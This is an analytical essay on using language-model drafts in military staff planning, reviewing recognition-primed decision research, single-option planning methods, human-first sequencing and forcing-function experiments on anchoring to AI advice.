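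One of the fires looked more like staff planning than the others did. It burned at an oil pumping station for almost a week, nobody had handled a similar fire, and several departments had to coordinate. Officers relied on recognition at only 10 of its 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. They made many of the remaining decisions in consultation over several hours. A division staff planning an unfamiliar crossing over two days has more in common with these officers than with a chief at a house fire.

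The evidence that first options are good comes mainly from games. In 1995, Klein and three colleagues found that the first moves skilled chess players considered were usually good. Johnson and Raab found the same in handball, and players who dropped their first option for a later one tended to choose worse. The chess players who overlooked a three-move win don't contradict this, because the smothered mate they saw first also won, but they do show that a good first option can keep people from noticing a better one.

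Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) studied command decisions in the navy. Thunholm (2000), in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*, cites their work, along with other research, as evidence that experienced decision makers put more effort into understanding the situation than into weighing alternative solutions in parallel. If that is right, these decision makers apply much of their skill before any option exists.

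### Planning methods that start from one option

Schmitt and Klein's *A Recognitional Planning Model* (1999) turned the theory into a planning method, drawing on their observations of Army, Navy and Marine command posts. In the Recognitional Planning Model (RPM), the commander works out what the mission requires and thinks of a rough COA at the same time, usually with a few trusted advisers. The staff checks whether the COA is feasible and breaks it into tasks. It then war-games that single COA against several enemy COAs, whereas the usual practice is to test three friendly COAs against the most likely enemy one. If the COA holds up, it becomes the plan and the staff completes the order.

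The staff can return to an earlier stage at any point. If a planner thinks of a better COA while working out the details, the commander can adopt it or have the staff develop both. Schmitt and Klein describe a division planning cell of four officers who used this approach to produce a revised order in 35 minutes.

The method's designers wanted the commander at the center because, in a study of a regimental command post by Klein, Schmitt and others, the commander could produce better options than his staff in a fraction of the time. They recommended software for execution details and documents, but thought it unsuitable for generating a COA because attempts to do this by analytical procedure generally produced "sterile, unsatisfactory concepts." That judgment is from 1999 and is weak evidence about current language models, but it shows that the designers were relying on the commander for the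 first option.

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish Army officer with a doctorate in psychology, built his own method on the RPM. His first study of how experienced commanders make decisions was a staff-course thesis, according to the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the armed forces* (2021). The Swedish Army's method at the time had 21 steps before the order, and its officers learned to write three fairly detailed COAs, each running to the end of the battle. Thunholm thought this took too long and left too little time for understanding the situation. He also doubted that three such COAs could capture a fight in which each side keeps reacting to the other.

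Thunholm's alternative, Planning Under Time-pressure (PUT), has the staff work out what it must accomplish, how it can do so and how it shall do so, in that order. In *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006), planners answer the second question by sketching several conceptual COAs, then develop only one into a full plan. The standard method therefore still includes a brief search for alternatives, although a quicker version leaves out the sketches. Thunholm designed the standard method with research on cognitive biases in mind.

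Trials of these methods have gone fairly well. In two experiments, Thunholm found that officers decided significantly faster and more confidently with PUT than with the old Swedish method. Their plans were about as good in one experiment and better in the other. In 2003, an Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth tried the RPM for two weeks with a brigade staff, whose members estimated that it took at least 30 percent less time than the MDMP. But they felt they tended to rush mission analysis, and in every round they insisted on running an optional exercise for finding fatal flaws.

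*Development and Evaluation of an Intuitive Operations Planning Process* (Bruyn Martin, Bandali and colleagues, 2006) compared a similar one-COA-at-a-time method with the standard Canadian process. The new method did better on efficiency, workload and the quality of the planning products, but participants trusted it less and thought it more likely to lead to serious errors. Some were reluctant to commit to one COA, and teams worried about settling on a bad one too soon or depending on the commander's experience and force of personality.

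Developers of the methods ran or helped report most of these trials, and the Canadian researchers acknowledge that they needed more teams and more varied scenarios. In every trial, people came up with the COAs.

### The argument for planning from a draft

The case for a single machine option can be set out in four lines:

1. An expert's first option is usually good.
2. Under time pressure, simulating one option works better than comparing several.
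3. A language model's draft can serve as the first option.
4. Therefore, a staff short of time may plan from a single draft.

The conclusion would follow if each premise held for the staff and the model in question. The RPD research supports the first two premises in some circumstances but didn't test the third.

### When a first option deserves trust

In 2009, Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment has cues reliably linked to what happens next and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Chess and firefighting largely meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel sure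 of intuitions that aren't based on skill.

Some military planning tasks meet the conditions, such as estimating how long a bridge will take to build. But Thunholm, who designed a recognition-based method, writes that there is no general knowledge of how factors combine to let one battalion beat another, only speculative theories. If he is right, an officer's sense that a certain attack will succeed deserves less trust than a fire chief's sense that a roof will collapse. Exercises give some feedback, though it may reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the scenario.

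The same officer can therefore have good intuitions about one part of a plan and poor ones about another. Kahneman and Klein found this common among professionals. So the claim that an expert's first option is usually good holds for a commander who has often faced similar problems and learned how they turned out.

### When one option is enough

The trials give the second premise reasonable support, since working on one COA saved time without an obvious loss of quality. Lussier's groups also did better when they picked a candidate early. Schmitt and Klein also have a good answer to the worry that the COA may fail late in the process. If a COA takes four hours to develop and test, and a final comparison takes two, then developing and comparing three COAs takes 14 hours, while developing one that fails completely and a second that works takes eight.

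This arithmetic holds only if options are slow to produce. A model can write a second and third option in about a minute, so a staff that uses a model has less reason to stop at the first. Checking the options still takes hours, but a commander could look at several rough ideas and have the staff check only one, much as Thunholm's standard method prescribes.

The advantage also depends on the staff noticing that a COA has failed. Schmitt and Klein never saw a war game invalidate one. They think earlier analysis will probably have ruled out a flawed COA by then. Some of that analysis happens while planners are inventing the COA, since they can't form a reasonable one without some idea of whether it is feasible. The rest happens when the staff works out the details. A model's COA would still go through the staff's detailed analysis, which can reveal a fuel shortage, for example, but it would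 miss the earlier scrutiny unless someone repeated it.

### One crossing, planned twice

The difference is clearest when the commander and the model propose the same course of action. Suppose a brigade has to take a town across a river. For two nights its commander has read reports of enemy artillery moving south. He has seen this before and recognizes that the enemy expects the attack in the south and is thinning out its forces in the north. An armored crossing in the north comes to mind. He expects enemy patrols on the northern bank to become less frequent. When he runs through the attack in his mind, he sees the tanks jam on the only road to the bridge, so he has the engineers open a second one.

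That evening, reconnaissance reports that northern patrols have doubled. He expected the opposite, and he asks whether the enemy moved the guns as a deception. He holds the brigade back, sends a patrol to look for hidden positions and asks the staff to develop a plan for the southern ford.

Now suppose the commander is busy, and the staff gives the order and the same reports to a language model. The model's draft also proposes an armored crossing in the north, "where enemy defenses are weakest." The staff simulates the attack, finds the traffic jam and adds the second road. When the report of doubled patrols arrives, the planners take it to mean somewhat stronger resistance at the crossing site and add half an hour of artillery fire, when they should have questioned the plan itself.

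| Check | The option came from the commander | The same option came from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Why the north? | He can point to the artillery movements | The draft offers reasons, but they may not explain why the model chose the north |
| What should happen next? | He expects fewer patrols | Nobody expects anything in particular unless the staff works it out |
| Is this a familiar problem? | He may notice that nothing comes to mind and slow down | The draft can be just as fluent for an unfamiliar problem |
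| Will the attack work? | He simulates it, knowing what it depends on | The staff simulates it from what is on the page |
| Are there enough fuel, roads and bridges? | The staff calculates | The staff calculates |

When the option comes from a machine, all of the calculations and part of the simulation remain, but the link between the concept and the reading of the enemy that justified it is lost. A commander who develops the option himself has that link because he recognized the situation and simulated the action.

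A rough calculation shows why this could matter even if the model has better ideas. Let q be the chance that a proposed COA is sound and d the chance that the staff catches an unsound one. If the staff keeps trying COAs of the same quality until one passes, and never rejects a sound one, then

chance that the adopted plan is unsound = (1 − q)(1 − d) ÷ [q + (1 − q)(1 − d)]

Suppose 80 percent of the commander's options are sound, and he and his staff catch 90 percent of the others. The chance that an accepted plan is unsound is 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2 percent. Now suppose 90 percent of the model's options are sound, but without the expectations the staff catches only half of the bad ones. The chance rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5 percent. About 95 percent of the model's options would have to be sound to match the commander's 2 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured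 how much detection suffers when the option comes from a model. If detection doesn't suffer, whichever source has the higher share of sound options will produce fewer unsound plans.

### What a defender of the draft can reply

The example may be unfair to the staff, since a commander can mentally simulate an option no matter who proposed it. He can read the draft, remember the artillery movements and work out what should happen if the north is really weak. If he does, he restores most of the missing checks. But he has then done the recognition himself and is using the draft as a proposal to test against it. A complete plan may make this work seem unnecessary, or lead him to look mainly for facts that support the northern option.

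Armies have also always managed with subordinates proposing options, though Schmitt and Klein wanted to change that practice because they thought it wasted the commander's experience. A captain who proposes the northern crossing differs from a machine-written draft because he can explain his reasoning, will probably read the next reports, and may speak up when they surprise him. A commander can also judge him by his earlier proposals.

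Plans written by people can lose this link too. Schmitt and Klein observed that much of a planning team's understanding was lost when it handed the plan to another section, and that officers executing plans often ignored the documents because they didn't know the logic behind them. A planner who receives a model's draft is in a similar position, though they can question the model. A system that receives every new report could also track expectations and flag surprises. This would restore some of the checks if its warnings proved reliable, but it would be a different tool from one that only writes a draft.

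The strongest argument for planning from a model's first option is that the model may draw on more cases than any officer. It was probably trained on accounts of hundreds of river crossings, while many commanders have planned only a handful, so its first option could easily be better than theirs, especially if the staff is inexperienced. However, written accounts leave out a lot. One fire officer at a chemical plant judged from heat waves and steam when the storage tanks had cooled enough to switch from water to foam, and few written histories record such subtle cues. Accounts of past battles also don't give the model feedback on its own plans.

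Software can get such feedback in other ways. Chess programs improve by playing, and their first choices are now better than a grandmaster's. A planning model trained on thousands of simulated battles might become similarly reliable, to the extent that the simulations resembled war. But the reason to trust it would then be its measured record. The finding that fire officers' first ideas tend to work would not be further evidence that the model is reliable. Nor is it further evidence for the Air Force tools, some of which evaluators gave high viability rates.

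### What the theory supports

RPD research supports a commander who directs a single COA early, provided he knows this kind of problem well, tests the COA and is willing to drop it. It also gives a better reason for doing so than lack of time, which is Army doctrine's justification. Wallin (2024), in *Rethinking Military Planning for Modern Warfare*, suggests that commanders think out loud in front of a small group of advisers. Had the commander in the example done this, the staff would have heard about the artillery and could have noticed the patrols even if he was asleep.

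The level of command also matters. Wallin, a Swedish Army staff officer, writes that his army uses PUT mainly at lower tactical levels. He wants to extend it upward, but accepts that operations that combine several domains or depend heavily on logistics need more systematic analysis. A battalion commander who has practiced hasty attacks for years is a better candidate for one-option planning than a joint headquarters facing an unfamiliar campaign.

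A model fits more easily into the later stages of these methods. Once the commander has chosen a northern crossing, the model can draft tasks for the units, write up the order or propose enemy COAs for the war game. The RPM calls for several enemy COAs, which a tired staff may not have time to write. The commander still knows why he chose the north, and an enemy plan he hadn't expected could expose a weakness in his reading of the situation.

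Recognition-primed decision theory does not justify adopting a model's draft plan because "experts only consider one option anyway." Klein's fire officers could rely on one option because they had recognized the type of fire, knew what it should do next and were there to notice if it didn't. A staff that plans from a model's draft needs other grounds for trusting it, such as a record of how the model's plans have fared on similar problems, or the staff's own assessment of the enemy.

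## Planning before consulting the model

A commander who thinks of a course of action himself knows why he chose it. A staff that uses a model can keep some of that knowledge by writing down its own view before anyone opens the model's draft. This rule, called human-first sequencing, takes little effort and is easy to explain, but experiments on it have had mixed results. In some, people did better when they saw the AI's answer first.

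### Why the order should matter

Suppose a planner writes down an estimate of six days for the crossing, then reads a draft that allows ten. He now has a four-day difference to explain. He may still settle on nine, but he can see that he changed his estimate, a colleague can ask why, and the staff can calculate his weight of advice.

The record also makes agreement and disagreement more informative. If a planner chose the north before reading a draft that recommends it, the agreement is some evidence for the north, but agreement reached after reading the draft adds very little. Disagreement shows the staff which assumptions to check. For example, estimates of six and ten days may reflect different assumptions about enemy fire on the bridge site.

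Finally, written sketches preserve ideas that the draft would have displaced. Suppose each of three planners, working alone, has a 30 percent chance of thinking of the southern ford. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If reading a northern draft first cuts each planner's chance to 10 percent, the staff's chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real benefit of three sketches is probably smaller because planners with the same training tend to miss the same things.

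Some general evidence supports keeping the two judgments separate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a method that combines independent human and AI judgments, with a human approving the final choice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, the method beat showing people the AI's advice with an explanation, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. The researchers found that people who see advice first don't distinguish good advice from bad well enough, and that overall they rely on it too little. However, the method uses a fixed procedure to combine two answers to the same question, whereas a staff has to reconcile two plans by discussion.

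### Radiologists and physicians who answered first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then saw the output and could revise them. The AI marked a finding with a red triangle whenever its confidence reached 60 percent.

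Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 71 percent of the marked findings, compared with 65 percent for those who gave their own answer first. With so few radiologists, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would appear about 7 percent of the time even if order made no difference.

Comparing findings just above and just below the 60 percent line better isolates the triangle's influence, because the AI scores them nearly the same and the triangle therefore carries little information. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20 percent of the findings just below the line and 48 percent of those just above it, a 28-point jump. Among those who answered before seeing it, the share rose from 25 to 40 percent, or 15 points. Part of each jump may reflect real differences between the findings, so the 13-point difference between the jumps is the better estimate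 of the effect of seeing the triangle first.

The effect of order came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. This analysis was not planned in advance, but it suggests that a draft might change a plan's supporting details more than the decision that gets the most attention.

Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91 percent for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 90 percent for those who gave their own answer first. The comparison below covers only findings on which radiologists usually agree, so the correct answers are more reliable.

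| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI at once | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first therefore reduced both the harm from bad advice and the benefit of good advice. It did not take longer; both groups spent about 190 seconds per image.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared physicians who saw a language model's analysis before giving their own with physicians who saw it afterward. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven read the model's analysis first. The other 43 began by answering with ordinary reference sources, then pasted what they had written into the model, read its response, and decided whether to revise their answers.

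The physicians who answered first scored 75 percent before they saw the model's response and 82 percent afterward. Those who read the model's analysis first scored 85 percent. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so order may still matter. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor acts on, the group that read the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

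This result counts against human-first sequencing, at least when the model is good. GPT-4 alone scored 87 percent, and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so physicians who relied on it were usually right to do so. A trial that included many bad suggestions might have favored human-first sequencing.

Older studies are consistent with the radiologists' results. According to the review in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who decide before seeing the AI's recommendation rely less on wrong recommendations, but experts who do so also make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are. One study it covers found no difference in accuracy between deciding before and after seeing the recommendation.

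### Ideas, essays and the clock

Planners have to come up with COAs before they can judge them. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The rest had to save at least three ideas of their own before the software gave them access to GPT-4.

People who used the model from the start wrote ideas closer to the model's, with an average overlap score of 0.90 compared with 0.65 for people who began alone. Some of that difference follows from the design, because the people who began alone had written three ideas before seeing any of the model's. They also spent about 24 percent longer on the task and produced more ideas, 5.6 on average instead of 3.9, though the difference in the number of ideas fell just short of statistical significance. The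 variety within each person's set of ideas did not clearly differ between the groups, so the experiment is good evidence that early access makes people's ideas resemble the model's, but not that it narrows each person's range.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment that varied when participants could use an LLM and how much time they had. The task resembles staff work more closely. Each of the 393 online participants played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated if the city dropped its lawsuits. They had seven documents of uneven reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. The LLM, a GPT-4o chatbot, could answer questions about the documents. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgments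 about sources, and lost points for errors.

| When the chatbot was available | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the session | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With thirty minutes, people who began alone scored higher. The reversal as a whole is very unlikely to be due to chance, but no two groups given thirty minutes differed significantly in score, so the advantage of starting alone is only a trend.

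The participants who had the chatbot for the first ten minutes of a thirty-minute session seem to have gained little from the twenty minutes they then had to themselves. Compared with people who had the chatbot early in the short session, they produced only 0.28 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't raised. Among people who got the chatbot last, those in the long session produced 1.80 more such arguments than those in the short one. The measure favors people who saw less of the chatbot's output, since fewer of their arguments could match it. Still, the pattern resembles that of the chess players who remained slow after the familiar solution was gone.

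In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes on average, so the ten-minute group had half that time and the thirty-minute group had one and a half times as much. A staff can judge which group is closer to its own situation. The scores count arguments, so they can't show whose decision was better.

A weaker version of the rule would have planners read the order and the intelligence reports before the draft, without writing anything down. A preprint by Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), *Bias by Necessity*, comes close to testing this. In its first experiment, 289 people answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Nile. They saw an obviously wrong number (the anchor) either before or after some background information. Reading the background first reduced anchoring. On a scale where 0 means repeating the anchor and 1 means answering correctly, scores averaged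 0.68 when the background came first and 0.51 when the anchor came first.

The preprint's result should be treated with caution because its figures are inconsistent. It reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within the 0.35 to 0.55 range predicted by its theory. But the effect is about 0.79 when calculated from its reported averages and standard deviations, and about 0.76 when calculated from its test statistic, both outside that range. The preprint also cites Jacowitz and Kahneman for its anchoring score, although the score differs from their anchoring index, and its preregistrations are available only on request. Even if the direction of the result holds, it is weak evidence about planners because the participants answered trivia questions without any AI advice.

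### A brigade that built its courses of action by hand

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie describe how their brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where Army brigades fight practice campaigns. The plans officer stood at a map with the commander and the operations officer and worked out the concepts by hand from the terrain, the enemy's position and the commander's intent, instead of asking a model for COAs.

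In the twelfth hour of planning, he talked through the plan for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the conversation, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order in the Army's format. The brigade produced three orders this way in about 23 hours each, which left its battalions two-thirds of the available time, the share the Army wants subordinate units to have.

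The example shows that a staff can save time with a model without letting it propose the plan. The staff chose a concept before using the model, so the model had little chance to displace it. Speaking the plan aloud also left a transcript that the staff could compare with the finished order.

But the brigade did use AI before the staff built COAs by hand. AI tools extracted tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order, and the operations officer went into the mission analysis briefing with a draft the tools had structured. The staff checked the draft, but a false assumption in it could still have shaped the hand-built COAs, as with the northern bridge. The tools also made mistakes that matter to a plan, including inventing control measures and getting travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains say the section chiefs caught these errors, but the captains can only report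 errors that somebody noticed.

The three captains took part in the planning they describe, and they had no similar brigade planning without AI to compare it with. They believe the pace was much faster than most brigades manage, but a well-trained staff might have been fast anyway. They also don't report how many COAs the staff developed or how good the plans were, so the rotation is evidence that the method is workable, but not that it reduces anchoring.

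### A timetable for 24 hours

Nobody will follow the rule unless it has a place in the schedule. The timetable below is for a staff with 24 hours to plan. It divides the time as Field Manual 5-0 proposes, with about seven hours for mission analysis and five for COA development.

| Hours | What the staff does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Analyzes the mission; each section writes its own assumptions and open questions before opening the model's | Lists tasks, limits and deadlines from the order |
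| 7–8 | Three planners sketch COAs separately, without talking to one another | Drafts COAs, which nobody opens yet |
| 8–9 | Files the sketches with the time on them, compares them, then opens the model's draft | Answers questions about its draft |
| 9–12 | Develops the COAs and logs every major change from the sketches | Helps with calculations that someone can check |
| 12–24 | War-games and compares the COAs, briefs the commander and writes the order | Turns the spoken plan into a draft order |

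A sketch can fit on one page and should give the main effort, the crossing site, the task of each major unit and the assumption that would ruin the plan if it were false. It should also record what the enemy is expected to do next if the planner's reading of the situation is correct. If later reports contradict that prediction, the staff has a written reason to reconsider.

The officer who runs the model should give it the order, the intelligence reports and the commander's guidance, but not the sketches, because models also anchor on people's answers. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the model had received them, and 3 percent of the time when it had not. The model had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026)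 found that, in a survival ranking task, the more of a person's initial errors an assistant repeated in its advice, the less accurate that person's final ranking was.

Each change takes only one line in the log. For example, a planner might sketch a crossing at the southern ford, then move the main effort to the northern bridge after reading the model's draft, which lists that route as six hours faster. She writes down the change and the reason, and an engineer checks the travel times. If the only reason she can give is that the draft uses the northern route, the southern sketch stays in the comparison.

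The separate hour takes about 4 percent of the 24-hour window but about a fifth of the time for COA development, so planners will notice the lost time. It also occupies three people who could be doing other work. No experiment has tested this timetable with a staff.

### Objections to the rule

People also get stuck on their own first ideas, as the chess experts did, so the rule may only replace one anchor with another. The radiologists who answered first changed their provisional diagnoses in only 70 of 10,560 cases, or about 5 percent of those in which they had disagreed with the AI. Writing an idea down may also make it harder to give up.

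Three separate sketches keep the staff from depending on one person's first idea, though they don't make any one planner more flexible. This works only if the sketches differ. If all three go north because the planners attended the same courses, the staff is still anchored on one idea, and the commander may need to assign someone to sketch a southern option.

Consulting the model afterward may also make people less attached to their own view. In the thirty-minute sessions run by Zhi and colleagues, people who got the chatbot last wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer before they got the chatbot, and then added an average of 2.2 arguments in its favor that the chatbot had also raised.

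A harder objection is that planners who commit to a plan first may ignore a model that plans better than they do. The radiologists' AI was more accurate than either group, but those who answered first found it useful for only 17 percent of the images, compared with 36 percent for those who saw its output from the start. Those who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported something the AI had not marked.

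The physicians who answered first were much more willing than the radiologists to change their answers. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12. Unlike the radiologists, they had to state for each case whether they were keeping or revising their answer, and the model usually showed them a table of agreements and disagreements with criticisms of both sides. These steps may explain the difference, although the trial didn't test them separately. A staff could copy them by logging both the changes it makes and the major features of the draft it rejects, with a reason for each rejection. But if the model has a strong record on similar problems, the physicians' results suggest that reading its draft first may be better.

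The most practical problem is that people under pressure may not plan before consulting the model. In the physicians' trial, 6 of the 43 people told to answer first broke the procedure at least once, for example by pasting in a case without their own answers. Nobody in the other group broke the procedure. The session lasted only an hour and had a facilitator present, so a tired staff at three in the morning will presumably do worse. The War College team that organizers had discouraged from using AI asked it for a solution as soon as the game's rules allowed.

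The three captains advise brigades to write their limits on AI into standing procedures before operations put them under pressure. Software can help by locking the draft until the planners have filed their sketches, as it did in the experiment by Qin and colleagues.

The procedure should also specify when to drop the rule, because the ten-minute essays suggest that people with far too little time may do better starting with the model. A brigade might set the limit at six hours, for example. With less time than that, the commander could skip the separate sketches and open the draft at once, provided he makes that decision himself and the staff records it, as it would if he directed a single COA.

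## Checks that make planners think before accepting a draft

A staff that has already read the draft can't benefit from human-first sequencing, but it can add a step that makes planners stop and reason about the draft before accepting it. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function.

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often misdiagnose patients because they put the evidence together badly, not because they lack knowledge. A forcing function is a step added at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a requirement to rule out an alternative. For example, a doctor about to record acid reflux might first have to write down why the pain isn't caused by a clot in the lung. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than courses on common biases do. They then tested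 the idea on people using an AI.

### Making people wait for the AI's answer

The study's 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each one, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and listed four substitutes, showing how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. The AI picked the right ingredient three-quarters of the time.

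Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation right away, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others had one of three forcing functions, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the picture.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
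| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions reduced agreement with it and more than tripled the share of correct choices. But people without AI still did much better on the same questions.

Across all questions, the forcing functions made almost no difference to accuracy. The AI was wrong on three of every twelve questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the other nine fell from roughly 72 percent to 67. Participants apparently became less willing to follow the AI's advice, whether good or bad, as did the veterinary radiologists who answered first.

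The three forcing functions did not differ significantly in their effects, although the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference. If this result holds for planners, a delay built into the software might work as well as a written answer.

People rated the designs with forcing functions as more complex. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less on average, but those differences could be due to chance. However, participants who trusted and liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. A commander who chooses a planning tool based on how much his staff likes it may therefore choose the one they check least.

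Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A fully correct answer required both the right ingredient and the best substitute. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people high in need for cognition. Among people low in it, the rise from 3 to 6 percent could be due to chance. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, so people who dislike effortful thinking can benefit too.

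### Later tests, including one on plans

Later results are mixed. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Changing how a language model presents its advice has also had limited success. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions and made estimates from images, then saw a model's advice and could change their answers. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain passages highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it. These changes made people follow wrong advice less often, but generally did not help them both accept good advice and reject bad advice. In some conditions, people even became more confident after wrongly following or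 rejecting the advice.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested checks on plans, though the plans were for writing tasks such as analyzing product reviews. Their 214 participants reviewed outlines written by GPT-4o, each shown with a text based on it. Three of the five outlines had a planted error, which was a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

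People who answered the assumptions question accepted significantly fewer faulty outputs than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no check. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so asking a staff which check it finds useful may lead to the wrong choice.

A second analysis, adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes this result hard to interpret. The raw figures rank the assumptions group as the most accurate of the four, but the adjusted analysis reverses the whole order and puts that group last, significantly below the group with no check. It also makes outlines with errors seem easier to judge than those without. The analysis may have counted wrong answers as right ones, in which case the assumptions question helped rather than did harm. Until this is settled, staffs can't use the experiment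 to choose which question to ask.

### When disagreeing takes more work

A check can backfire if it makes rejecting a suggestion harder than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Everyone marked each figure as right or wrong, and half also had to enter the correct value for any they marked wrong.

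Requiring the extra work made people flag fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. They were no less accurate overall, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared in an adjusted analysis.

If the draft puts the main effort in the north, and a planner has to justify moving it south but not leaving it there, the planner has a similar incentive to agree with the draft. A log of changes should therefore also require a reason for each major feature the staff keeps.

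The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Planners may likewise correct a wrong grid reference but miss a flaw in the concept.

People who were skeptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, but four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so rejecting a suggestion was right more often than accepting one. The skeptics also rejected more of the correct suggestions, so skepticism would help less with a draft that is mostly sound. The result therefore doesn't show that a commander should give every review to the staff's biggest skeptic.

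### Considering the opposite

A person can reduce anchoring by considering the opposite, or listing reasons the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years of experience. An experimenter brought a dented ten-year-old Opel to their workplaces and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some of them he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others 5,000, then asked what it was worth. Before half of them answered, he added that a friend thought his figure was too low (if he had said 2,800) or too high (if he had said 5,000), and asked for arguments against it.

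| | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments requested | 2,520 marks | 3,563 marks | 1,043 marks | 0.47 |
| Arguments against the figure requested | 2,783 marks | 3,130 marks | 347 marks | 0.16 |

The index here uses averages instead of medians. Asking for counterarguments reduced the gap by two-thirds. Each of the four groups had only 15 experts, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

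Selective accessibility predicts this result. If the figure of 5,000 marks brings the car's good points to mind, asking for counterarguments should make rust and high mileage easier to recall. The insufficient-adjustment account doesn't directly predict the result, but is compatible with it if the counterarguments change which prices seem plausible. Scale distortion gives no obvious reason to expect it, since remembering rust shouldn't change how large a number seems. Other researchers have had trouble replicating evidence for selective accessibility, which doesn't invalidate this result but weakens the case for expecting the same benefit elsewhere.

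The friend's opinion may also have influenced the experts, because it told them which way someone else thought the price should move. In a second experiment, 31 students estimated political probabilities after seeing anchors they believed were random. Listing arguments moved their estimates in the direction of those arguments, but did not significantly change the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors.

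Counterarguments may push an estimate away from the anchor without making the person less sensitive to the anchor. That helps only if the anchor is wrong. Mussweiler and colleagues warn that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment. If a draft correctly allows ten days for a crossing, an engineer who lists only reasons for a shorter time may settle on too low an estimate. He should check those reasons before changing the estimate.

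The experts also found fewer arguments against the 2,800-mark figure, which was closer to their own average estimate. Planners may similarly struggle to criticize a plausible draft, even if it has a serious flaw.

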